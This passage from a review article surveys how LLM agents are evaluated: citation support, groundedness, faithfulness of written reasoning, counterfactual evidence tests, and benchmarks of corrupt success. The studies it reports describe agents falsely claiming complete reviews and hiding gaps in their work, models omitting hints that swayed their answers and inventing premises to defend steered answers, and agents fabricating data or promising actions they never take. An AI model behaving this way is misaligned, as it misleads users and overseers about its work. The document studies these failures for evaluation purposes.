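Claude Haiku 4.5 filled 140 of 196 gaps (71%), and Llama 3.1 8B filled 161 of 178 (90%). After Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the text and to admit what it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. The high rates therefore mostly reflect a lack of clear instructions. The added sentence also led Llama to withhold 7% of the answers it could have given. The study is a pilot with 30 cases written by one person, but the method would suit investigations, where the evaluator often knows which questions the available records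 leave open.

### Why published rates differ so much

The largest audits cover research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to popular search and research systems in August 2025. 168 of the questions were about contested issues, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

Each answer is scored using two grids, both with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources actually support it, according to an LLM judge. Citation accuracy is the share of citations in the first grid that also appear in the second. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, so its accuracy is 4/7. The second grid also shows which statements no listed source supports, whether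 or not they have a citation.

Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40–80%, though their results include 31.4% for GPT-5 with web search. The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure seems inconsistent with that mode's citation accuracy of 58%. Its average answer had about 30 statements and six citations, so three or four citations should have been correct, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support. For both figures to hold, most of the correct citations would have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The judge's decisions about support correlated only moderately with people's (0.62), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

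Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 newer models. The links worked at least 94% of the time for every frontier model, and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims attached to them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives higher figures, 78–94%, from DeepResearch Bench, one of the two sources of Onweller and colleagues' questions.

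Differences between the models explain some of this gap, but the scoring rules matter too. Onweller and colleagues check each citation separately, so a claim that combines two sources can fail against both. Gao and colleagues would check the two sources together and might accept the claim. Onweller and colleagues also apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so they may check a source against claims the agent didn't mean to attribute to it.

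When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately. That may be right, but the scoring rules may also explain part of the drop. These rules are strict about claims that draw on several sources, and an agent that reads more sources probably writes more such claims.

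Evaluators also disagree about pages they can't open. Venkit and colleagues exclude them, which removes about 15% of the links. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) instructs its judge to label a claim "insufficient" if its source leads to a "page not found" message, so the claim counts against the agent.

Rates per run aren't comparable with rates per claim. Sakib and colleagues' 12.6% figure for fabricated content is a share of trajectories. If each claim in a ten-claim report had an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, about 40% of reports would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

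A low score may also reflect poor citation more than invented claims. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) separate the two in research systems where several agents pass notes to one another. They compare each sentence with the information received by the agent that wrote it. A sentence that this information doesn't support is a hallucination. A supported sentence may still rely on an uncited note, lack a citation, or cite only some of the sources it needs.

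In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the agent that assembles those reports. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. A developer would need to make the agent stick to its notes to fix the hallucinations and keep track of its sources to fix the citation mistakes. People who classified 50 sentences by hand agreed with the automatic labels 76% of the time.

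### Support at each step

A final report can be fully supported even if the agent first reached its conclusion by guessing. For example, an agent might decide at step 2, without evidence, that the carrier lost the parcel, and only find support for that claim when it opens the carrier log at step 6.

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark that detects this by judging each reasoning step only on the evidence the agent had at the time. Three experts annotated 190 trajectories containing more than 1,800 steps. GPT-4.1-mini, whose labels agreed substantially with the experts', then scored 28,493 trajectories from small search agents answering factual questions.

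The evidence at each step gets one point for being clear and one for being sufficient, so its state is 0, 1 or 2. The groundedness of a trajectory is then

Σ (share of steps in evidence state k) × (share of those steps that are grounded), for k = 0, 1, 2

Scoring groundedness separately for each level of evidence quality shows whether an agent reasons badly or just has little to reason from. In SeekBench, the untrained model grounded roughly 8% of its steps when the evidence was poor, 49% when it was partial and 64% when it was good. An agent with these rates that had poor evidence for 60% of its steps, partial evidence for 20% and good evidence for 20% would have an overall groundedness of 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.27. With good evidence throughout, it would score 0.64 without reasoning any better.

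The highest average Shao and colleagues measured was 0.27, for Qwen-2.5-7B with a few examples in its prompt. Agents trained by reinforcement learning scored lower, although most of them answered more questions correctly. One trained agent retrieved a page naming Jack Dee as the winner of a television show, then wrote that it still had to find out who won. It searched again before giving the right answer.

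A score of 0.27 means that the judge marked 73% of the agent's steps as "not grounded", but the agent didn't necessarily invent something in each of them. Under the judge's instructions, a step that contains only a plan, such as "next I will search for the winner", also counts as not grounded, even though it makes no factual claim to support. This probably explains much of why every agent scored below 0.2 on planning steps. Steps that summarised retrieved information are a fairer test, and the best agent grounded 63% of those. Even that standard is strict, because a single premise without near-verbatim support makes the whole step ungrounded.

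### Inference and background knowledge

Strict grounding standards can penalise valid inferences, because an investigator is supposed to draw conclusions that no record states. If the carrier delivered a parcel on 3 May and the customer complained on 28 May, the complaint came 25 days later, but a judge looking for that number in the records won't find it. Mohammadi tested RAGAS, a popular grounding metric, on twenty answers. It gave none of them full marks, although five had no unsupported claims. It penalised arithmetic, advice and even the statement "I don't have that information".

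One solution is to grade the strength of the support. In *Large Language Model Agents for Evidence Based Genetic Disease Severity Classification*, Ghasemnejad, Argha and colleagues (2026) built an agent on GPT-4o that classifies the features of genetic diseases by severity, from Tier 1 (most severe) to Tier 4. It reads medical abstracts and must cite a source for every factual claim. On 898 expert-labelled features, it chose the right category 90.4% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the same model without the abstracts.

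A separate call to the same model compares each claim with its source. A claim stated directly in the source scores 1, a valid medical inference 0.9, a weak inference 0.6 and an unsupported claim 0. A report with seven directly stated claims, one valid inference, one weak inference and one unsupported claim would score (7 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0)/10 = 0.85.

By this rubric, between 5.7% (Tier 1) and 14.1% (Tier 4) of the agent's claims were unsupported. If only direct statements had counted as support, the share would have been 26–28% in every tier. Counting inferences as support therefore lowers the share of unsupported claims and makes the difference between tiers much larger.

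The rate in Tier 4 may be high because most features are in that tier for having no effect on how a person functions, and medical papers seldom mention the absence of an effect. Investigators have the same difficulty finding support for negative claims such as "nobody tampered with the account". The rates may also be too low overall, since the checker examined only sentences that ended with a citation and would have missed any invented sentence without one.

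A rubric still has to define which inferences count as supported. *CompareDR* has a useful rule that lets the judge combine several pieces of evidence but not supply a missing premise. The 25-day figure passes because both dates are in the records. "The carrier lost the parcel, since the customer is honest" fails because an honest customer could also have received the wrong item.

Mohammadi's rubric allows paraphrases and advice that doesn't state a fact, but it counts an added claim as unsupported even if the claim is true or hedged. Making the source stronger also counts, for example by turning "may" into "will". When the model was instructed to stay within the text, most of the remaining errors were of this kind. For example, one text said that many job sites prohibit bots, and the model answered with an unqualified "no". These cases are hard to judge. A stronger judge model found added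 claims in 17% and 19% of the covered parts, while the original judge had found them in 2% and 8%.

A separate problem is how to score claims that rest on background knowledge. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, defines a hallucination as a statement supported by neither the supplied documents nor the model's own knowledge. Counting the model's knowledge as support is fair, but an evaluator can't look up that knowledge. *GSAR* (2026), a method for checking multi-agent systems, also counts domain knowledge as support but distinguishes it from values that a tool has verified.

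A reasonable rule for investigations is to accept background knowledge about how the world works and require evidence for the facts of the case. The refund agent may assume that carriers normally scan parcels on delivery, but it needs evidence that this carrier scanned this parcel on 5 May.

### Claims about the agent's own work

Agents also make claims about what they did, such as "I read all the files", and the evidence for these claims is the trajectory. If the trajectory is complete, a program can check many of them without deciding what counts as a valid inference.

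*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) applied this check to twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The agents reviewed sets of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files would have fit into each model's context window, so the tasks were feasible. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews and did not pressure them to hide anything.

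A file counted as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools, including those of any subagents it had delegated work to. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. An LLM judge then compared each report with the list of files the agent had touched:

| What the report did | Incomplete runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
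| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues classify an incomplete run as misleading if it makes a false claim or doesn't disclose its gaps, and 80.4% of incomplete runs were misleading. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to delegate to subagents led them to cover more files, but 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

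The researchers had planted defects in the files to see whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. Agents missed defects mainly because they didn't read the relevant lines. The false claim doesn't cause the misses, but it leaves the user with no reason to check again.

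These rates may not apply to ordinary work. The scenarios were deliberately demanding, and Smyth and colleagues developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. But the check would work for any agent with a complete log. *LEDGER* (2026) proposes a tool for people who do such checks by hand. It arranges the log as a graph so that a reviewer can trace a reported result back to the actions and evidence behind it.

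The share of unsupported claims barely rises when an agent misreports its own work. In a report with 40 claims, a false "I read every file" adds only 2.5 percentage points, even though it affects how far the user trusts the other 39. If the agent leaves a gap in its work and doesn't disclose it, the share doesn't rise at all, because there is no claim to count. Evaluators therefore need to score claims about the agent's own work separately, and to compare what the agent disclosed with what the task required it to do.

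## The case for changing the evidence and watching the verdict

An agent's report can pass every grounding check even if none of its claims influenced the verdict. The refund agent could have opened the carrier log and quoted it accurately, but approved the request only because it approves nearly everything. Some researchers therefore treat written reasoning as weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. They prefer to change the evidence and test whether the verdict changes as it should.

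### Answers that precede the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a model's answer before it had written any reasoning. They gave five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations just before the reasoning began and calculated a direction:

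w = average activations before "yes" answers − average activations before "no" answers

For each new question, they measured how closely the activations pointed along w. They report the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

To test whether this direction affects the answer, they added a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote. This often flipped the answer, and more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. The models then defended the wrong answer, sometimes by inventing a premise, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", and sometimes by stating true premises and drawing a conclusion that didn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that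 limes were the cheapest.

The researchers kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. Steering also barely changed the answers of the one reasoning model tested, GPT-OSS 20B. Even among the smaller models, the prediction was worst for logic puzzles (AUC 0.69–0.88), where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. Early commitment is therefore best established for questions that a model can answer without working through them.

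### Influences that models leave out

Another approach is to insert something that could sway the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. Anthropic did this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same responses gave an average of 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1's rate in Young's experiment was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps partly because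 Young's hints were more explicit.

Which text the evaluator reads also matters. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. An evaluator who reads only an agent's report would miss most of these admissions.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, hints that pointed to wrong answers. Simple hints stated the answer, while complex hints required a calculation to reveal it. Every model chose the hinted answer more often with a simple hint than with no hint. GPT-5.5 had the most undisclosed use of simple hints, at 38 percentage points above its no-hint baseline. With complex hints, undisclosed use fell close to the baseline for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex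 hints often, but almost always disclosed them.

A likely reason is that models have to write out a long calculation to complete it. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also tended to write out calculations that they could have done silently. A refund agent would probably compare four records in writing, but "the account is old, so approve" takes so little work that the agent could apply it without writing it down. Written reasoning is therefore least reliable for revealing the crude shortcuts that evaluators most want to catch.

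Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful as far as it goes. They gave models a question without the hint, together with reasoning the models had written when they saw the hint but had not mentioned it. They then measured

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given the original reasoning)

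When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three tasks. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer even though it never mentioned the professor.

This is a good reply to the claim that written reasoning has no effect on the verdict, but it is less useful for finding out what influenced the verdict. Suppose a customer's polite tone leads the agent to describe the order history favourably, and that description leads it to approve the refund. The description is a cause of the verdict, but a reader would not learn from it that the tone mattered.

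### Conclusions that ignore the reasoning

Even when a model writes down everything it needs, its conclusion may not follow from what it wrote. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with Texas Hold'em poker. The models had to state their equity (roughly, their chance of winning), the pot odds (the cost of calling divided by the pot including that call), a decision rule, and their decision. The prompt supplied the rule, which was to raise when equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05, fold when equity was below the pot odds, and call otherwise.

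In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise because the equity was above 0.217, but the model called, citing its hand's "marginal strength".

Wang compared each decision with the one that the rule gave when a simulation calculated the equity, and sorted the errors by cause:

| Cause of error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
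|---|---|---|
| Wrong input (equity off by more than 0.15) | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Misapplied rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

The three causes need different remedies. A model with wrong inputs needs better estimates, while one that misapplies the rule needs to follow its own reasoning. Haiku was too cautious in 99.5% of its misapplications, so the problem was probably a habit of hedging rather than poor arithmetic. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

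These errors show that the rule the model wrote down did not determine its decision. They are not necessarily bad poker, since the rule is crude and a good player might well have called with that hand.

Wang also found that some apparent unfaithfulness came from the way it was measured. When a program inferred Haiku's conclusion from free text, 26.4% of Haiku's actions seemed to contradict that conclusion, compared with 0.7% when Haiku stated its conclusion on a labelled line.

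Other studies have found similar mismatches between what models write and what they then do. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined claims with conflicting evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side in 27 cases, and in 18 of them it had just listed evidence for the other side. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a source that kept failing. The agents called its results useless 97–100% of the time, but most rarely stopped using it for that reason.

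A careful grader could catch all of these mismatches by reading the transcript, so they are a reason to check each inference. The undisclosed hints are a stronger reason than the mismatches to run an experiment.

### Sensitivity and stability

The experiment yields two measures. Sensitivity is how often the verdict changes when the evaluator reverses or removes the decisive evidence. Stability is how often the verdict stays the same when the evaluator changes an irrelevant detail.

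sensitivity = verdicts that change / cases with altered decisive evidence

stability = verdicts that stay the same / cases with altered irrelevant details

In the refund case, the evaluator could rewrite the carrier log to show that the customer signed for the parcel. The right verdict would then be "not legitimate", but an agent that never opened the log would still answer "legitimate". To test stability, the evaluator could restore the log and make the account one month old. The three agents below all get the original case right:

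| How the agent decides | Log shows a signed delivery | Account is one month old |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the carrier log | Verdict changes | Verdict stays |
| Approves every request | Verdict stays | Verdict stays |
| Approves old accounts | Verdict stays | Verdict changes |

Evaluators need both measures, because the agent that approves everything is perfectly stable and an agent that changed its verdict after any edit would be perfectly sensitive. They should also rerun the unaltered case to measure random variation. An agent that ignores the log but gives a different verdict on 10% of reruns will appear to have a sensitivity of 10%.

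Removing evidence is harder to score than reversing it. Without the carrier log, the agent should usually say that it can't decide, so switching to "not legitimate" would be wrong. If the customer has also forwarded a loss notice, the verdict shouldn't change.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested legal reasoning by keeping the facts of a case the same and replacing the article of law that the model had to apply. Replacing evidence raises the same difficulty, because two articles can legitimately lead to the same outcome. The study therefore relies mainly on cases where the outcomes should differ.

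The experiment resembles the held-out variants that can expose a fixed shortcut, except that the evaluator compares each case with an altered version of itself. It can also test outputs other than verdicts. APTInvestBench, for example, removed network logs and compared the agents' citations.

### How agents respond to altered evidence

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this method on agents that take actions such as issuing refunds. They took 43 cases in which the evidence supported an action, then made one decisive record unavailable. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash still acted in 46.5–53.5% of cases. Among the cases where an agent had originally acted and gave valid output both times, the agent switched to not acting in only 45–47%.

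In 65 of the 66 runs where the agents acted without the record, they had queried the tool that should have returned it, although this doesn't show that they noticed it was missing. They responded better when a record contradicted the action than when the record was missing. In the 22 cases where Lin and colleagues could change a record so that it ruled the action out, the share in which the agents acted fell by 54.5–70.0 percentage points.

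Surprisingly, the agents became much less likely to act when the requester said that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory. DeepSeek acted in 6 of 43 cases, down from 23. Perhaps the assurance drew attention to the missing record.

Lin and colleagues also made changes that should not have affected the decision, such as adding urgent wording or irrelevant records. The irrelevant records led agents to make about one more query per case, but neither change clearly affected how often they acted. With about 43 cases per model, however, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

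An evaluator can also edit the evidence so that the agent's own stated reasons no longer apply. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes such a test for systems that match patients to clinical trials. When the researchers edited the records of rejected patients in this way, the decision changed in only 26.6–65.0% of cases, depending on the system. This tests faithfulness more directly than changing evidence chosen by the evaluator, but it can also penalise an incomplete explanation. If a patient is both too old and too ill for a trial and the system mentions only age, changing the age should not make the patient eligible.

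### Matched patient charts

Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PatientFlowSynth*, built a benchmark that tests whether agents notice missing or conflicting evidence. The agent searches a simulated patient's chart to check a claim, such as that the patient received a vaccine during the most recent completed visit. The patient and the question stay the same across four versions of the chart:

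| What the chart contains | Correct label |
|---|---|
| A completed vaccination | Supported |
| A vaccination marked "not done" | Refuted |
| Neither record | Insufficient evidence |
| Both records | Conflicting evidence |

Each version also comes with and without a plausible but irrelevant record, so the design can test stability as well as sensitivity. Matching the charts makes luck easier to detect. An agent that always answered "supported" would be right on 25% of the charts but would never get all four versions right. One that guessed at random would get all four right 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.4% of the time.

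The benchmark has 18,000 tasks based on 225 simulated patients. In the main experiment, Cuturrufo and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna that the record system marks a completed visit as "finished". Strict success, which requires the right labels, exact citations and a complete search, rose from 40.7% to 51.3%. But in the 900 cases where the evidence was missing, the share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3%.

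The search logs suggest why. Without the note, the agent failed to find the visit in 239 of these cases. A failed search naturally leads to the label "insufficient evidence", which happened to be correct. With the note, the agent found the visit every time but often chose the wrong label. In the 661 cases where it found the visit both with and without the note, accuracy changed by only 1.4 points. Many of the original correct answers were therefore probably unsound, and improving the search revealed this. A test with missing evidence can reward an agent for a failed search, so evaluators need to check the search as well as the label.

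Some failures to recognise missing evidence may instead come from unfamiliar rules. Cuturrufo and colleagues ran another test on edited, de-identified records from 74 real patients. When they told the model exactly how to interpret each record's status, its correct "insufficient evidence" labels rose from 1 of 148 to all 148.

### Justification without the true cause

One reply to the case for experiments is that a justification can be good even if it did not produce the answer. If the shop refuses a refund, the customer can ask whether the records support the refusal, regardless of how the model reached it. This is why some benchmarks score only logs and citations. Lin and colleagues' grading program checks whether the agent established each required fact before it acted, and does not read the agent's private reasoning. CliniCARE-Bench, a benchmark for clinical agents, does not inspect private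 reasoning either.

This seems right for reviewing a single verdict, but it is less convincing as a way to predict how the agent will handle the next case. An agent that approves every request and then looks for a supporting record will have good justifications whenever approval is correct. Its indifference to the evidence will show only when the records support refusal, and testers can create that situation by altering cases.

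### Unrealistic cases

Altered cases can contain mistakes or contradictions. If the carrier log shows a signed delivery but the carrier's later emails still describe the parcel as lost, a careful agent might rightly keep its verdict. In the clinical-trial test, a language model filtered out altered records that seemed invalid, but a clinician who checked a sample of those that remained judged only about 80% valid. If the other 20% were invalid, the best system's 65.0% could be anywhere from 56% to 81% on the valid records, depending on how often the invalid ones changed its decision.

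*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) reports somewhat better quality for altered evidence in fact-checking. A majority of three reviewers found that 88% of 100 items had the intended label and 92% looked plausible. A designer can reduce such errors by changing a single field and having a program recalculate the answer, as PatientFlowSynth does, but this works only if the answer follows from explicit rules.

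*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) found that a test with five documents predicted how agents would decide after reading 45 different ones, although the test missed some agents that were easy to influence. In a controlled comparison, changing which documents one agent saw affected its decisions, but changing only their order did not.

### Dependence is not sound inference

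That agent was sensitive and stable, but whoever chose its documents could steer it. High sensitivity can mean that an agent believes whatever it reads. InquiTree tests for this by planting false results, since an agent should not abandon a well-supported conclusion because of one bad result. The evaluator therefore has to work out how much the altered evidence should matter before counting a changed verdict as a success.

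An agent can also respond correctly to the decisive record without understanding it. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) separates two tests for this reason. The first changes which observations are available, to test whether the answer depends on them. The second keeps the observations fixed and compares explanations of them, to see how the model interprets the evidence.

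Suppose the refund agent refuses every request when the word "signed" appears in the carrier log. It would pass the original test, because its verdict would change when the log showed a signed delivery. But it would also refuse a customer whose log read "not signed for, parcel missing", or one whose parcel went to the wrong address, where a stranger signed for it. An evaluator could catch this shortcut by adding both logs to the test.

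## How often correct verdicts rest on unsound work

A team could reasonably skip the work of altering cases and reading logs if its agent rarely reached a correct verdict by unsound means. Researchers have found unsound work behind anywhere from 0% to more than 80% of correct results. Much of this variation comes from differences in what they count as unsound.

### Auditing hospital records

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the kind of investigation in the refund case. Agents audit real, de-identified records of past hospital patients from a single academic medical centre. Clinicians wrote 25 scenarios, and the researchers applied each one to 30 patients, making 750 cases. An agent can search a patient's notes, test results and medication, run calculations, and read a library of clinical guidelines, while the software logs every step.

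One scenario asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The main evidence is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The agent chooses among four verdicts, two of which mean that the record can't settle the question:

| Verdict | When it applies in this scenario |
|---|---|
| Yes | At least one creatinine value after the scan is 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline, or 1.5 times the baseline |
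| No | There are at least two values after the scan, and none shows such a rise |
| Lack of data | There is no usable baseline, or there are too few values to rule out a rise |
| Medically ambiguous | The patient is on long-term dialysis, for example, so the usual thresholds don't apply |

To define a defensible investigation, the clinicians also gave each scenario three to nine required record sources, four to eleven required findings, a list of steps the agent must take, and a list of three to eight shortcuts it must not take. These shortcuts include inferring an outcome from an administrative code alone and treating the time a doctor ordered a scan as the time it happened. An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, checks the report and the log against the lists of steps and shortcuts.

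Defect-free accuracy is the share of runs that reach the correct verdict without any prohibited shortcut. Here are the results for eight of the 16 systems, in percent. The last column is the gap divided by the accuracy.

| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Gap (points) | Correct verdicts with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 5.6 | 7 |
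| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9 | 65.6 | 8.3 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2 | 67.5 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 57.9 | 14.8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8 | 60.8 | 6.0 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4 | 56.1 | 10.3 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3 | 53.1 | 12.3 | 19 |

These eight systems include those with the highest and lowest accuracy and those with the largest and smallest gap. Across all 16 systems, between one in sixteen and one in five correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut. The losses differed enough between systems to change the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from seventh to twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Luna rose from twelfth to seventh.

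### Shortcuts and omissions

Defect-free accuracy penalises bad steps but not missing ones. Chatrath and colleagues describe a case that shows this. A patient with cirrhosis had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested for infection. The record could neither confirm nor exclude an infection, so the correct verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer instead. Seven of them took the same prohibited shortcut, claiming without a test result that the fluid was not infected.

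The other three systems returned the correct verdict without completing any of the required steps. One reported 95% confidence and another 0%. None had taken a prohibited shortcut, so all three count as defect-free. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost the reverse. It alone pointed out that an important possible cause had not been investigated, but it still answered "no".

The gap may therefore understate the true share of unsound verdicts. But a shortcut doesn't always undermine the verdict. If an agent confused the time of an order with the time of the scan, its run would count as defective even if both times led to the same answer.

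### Who decided the correct verdicts

The reference verdicts come mostly from language models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged every case using the clinicians' full criteria, and the majority verdict became the reference. The three agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. Clinicians decided the remaining 11, where all three verdicts differed.

Clinicians also checked a sample of 75 cases, 70 of which had a majority verdict. They agreed with the reference on all 46 unanimous cases and on 18 of the 24 split ones. If they disagreed at the same rate across all 183 split cases, they would dispute about 46 of the 750 reference verdicts, or 6%. Their agreement may make the models look more accurate than they are, because the clinicians read the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves. Still, clinical judgement varies too, and two clinicians who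 reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on only 80% of them.

With about 6% of the reference verdicts wrong, it is unwise to rank systems that differ by a point or two. These errors are less likely to explain why one system lost 4.8 points to shortcuts and another lost 14.8, since both were scored against the same verdicts. GPT-5.5's result is harder to trust because it voted on the reference verdicts, judged the shortcuts and was one of the systems tested, and it lost the fewest points to shortcuts. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also voted on the reference verdicts, and it lost the most.

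### The evidence behind the clinical verdicts

Chatrath and colleagues also scored retrieval and grounding. Of the record numbers that the agents cited, 98.5–100% were real. Claim-level precision, the share of claims that the cited evidence supports, ranged from 86.9% to 97.1%. Most of the unsupported claims were unverifiable rather than contradicted.

Coverage was lower. The agents queried 69–90% of the required sources. A correctly aimed query counts even if it returns nothing, because an empty result can show that evidence is missing. Their reports addressed 60–84% of the required findings and cited only 41–70% of the guidelines and policies that governed each case.

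Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest coverage of both sources and findings, which fits its large gap. Its claim-level precision was 90.3%, well within the normal range, so checking only its citations would not have revealed the problem. Searching broadly did not guarantee sound work either. Kimi K2.7 Code queried the most required sources but ranked fourth from last in accuracy and lost another 12.4 points to shortcuts. Across the systems, claim-level precision had no positive association with accuracy (rank correlation −0.28).

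### Corrupt success in customer service

*Beyond Task Completion* reports much higher rates. It tested GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. A success counted as corrupt if GPT-5, acting as judge, found that it failed any of six conditions. The agent had to follow the company's policy, describe it accurately, report data accurately, claim only actions it had taken, respect the customer's wishes, and answer the customer's questions.

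| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: clean successes | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, compared with 76–78% of Mistral's. In retail, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi, but a lower one when only clean successes were counted. Human reviewers read all 131 successes flagged as corrupt in one set of airline runs and confirmed about 94–95% of them. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the high rates, but the review doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

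Mistral often made up flight details or miscalculated refunds, while GPT-5 sometimes promised an action after the customer confirmed it but never carried it out. The test gives these serious failures the same penalty as an unanswered question, which may be unrelated to whether the agent reached the right decision. The paper acknowledges that it treats all violations as equally serious and suggests weighting them by risk.

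### What the logs say about the scores

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 13 models in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* and found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Eight had ambiguous instructions, eight had database or grading errors, and nine had a reference answer that was inconsistent with the airline's policy. An agent could pass one of those nine only by departing from the policy, so its success would probably count as corrupt in an audit. These faults can't explain the retail results, which show similar rates for GPT-5 and Mistral.

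When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks passed on all five attempts, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is 10. The agents had almost never passed the faulty tasks on all five attempts, so the score rose mainly because removing them halved the number of tasks and left the number of successes nearly unchanged.

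The paper uses such cases to argue that nobody can trust an agent's score without analysing its logs. A score may be too high because the agent took a shortcut, or too low because a tool was missing or the grader was too strict. Even an accurate score may not predict performance in real use. In 13 of the sound airline tasks, for example, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An agent can also take a dangerous step and still reach the right result.

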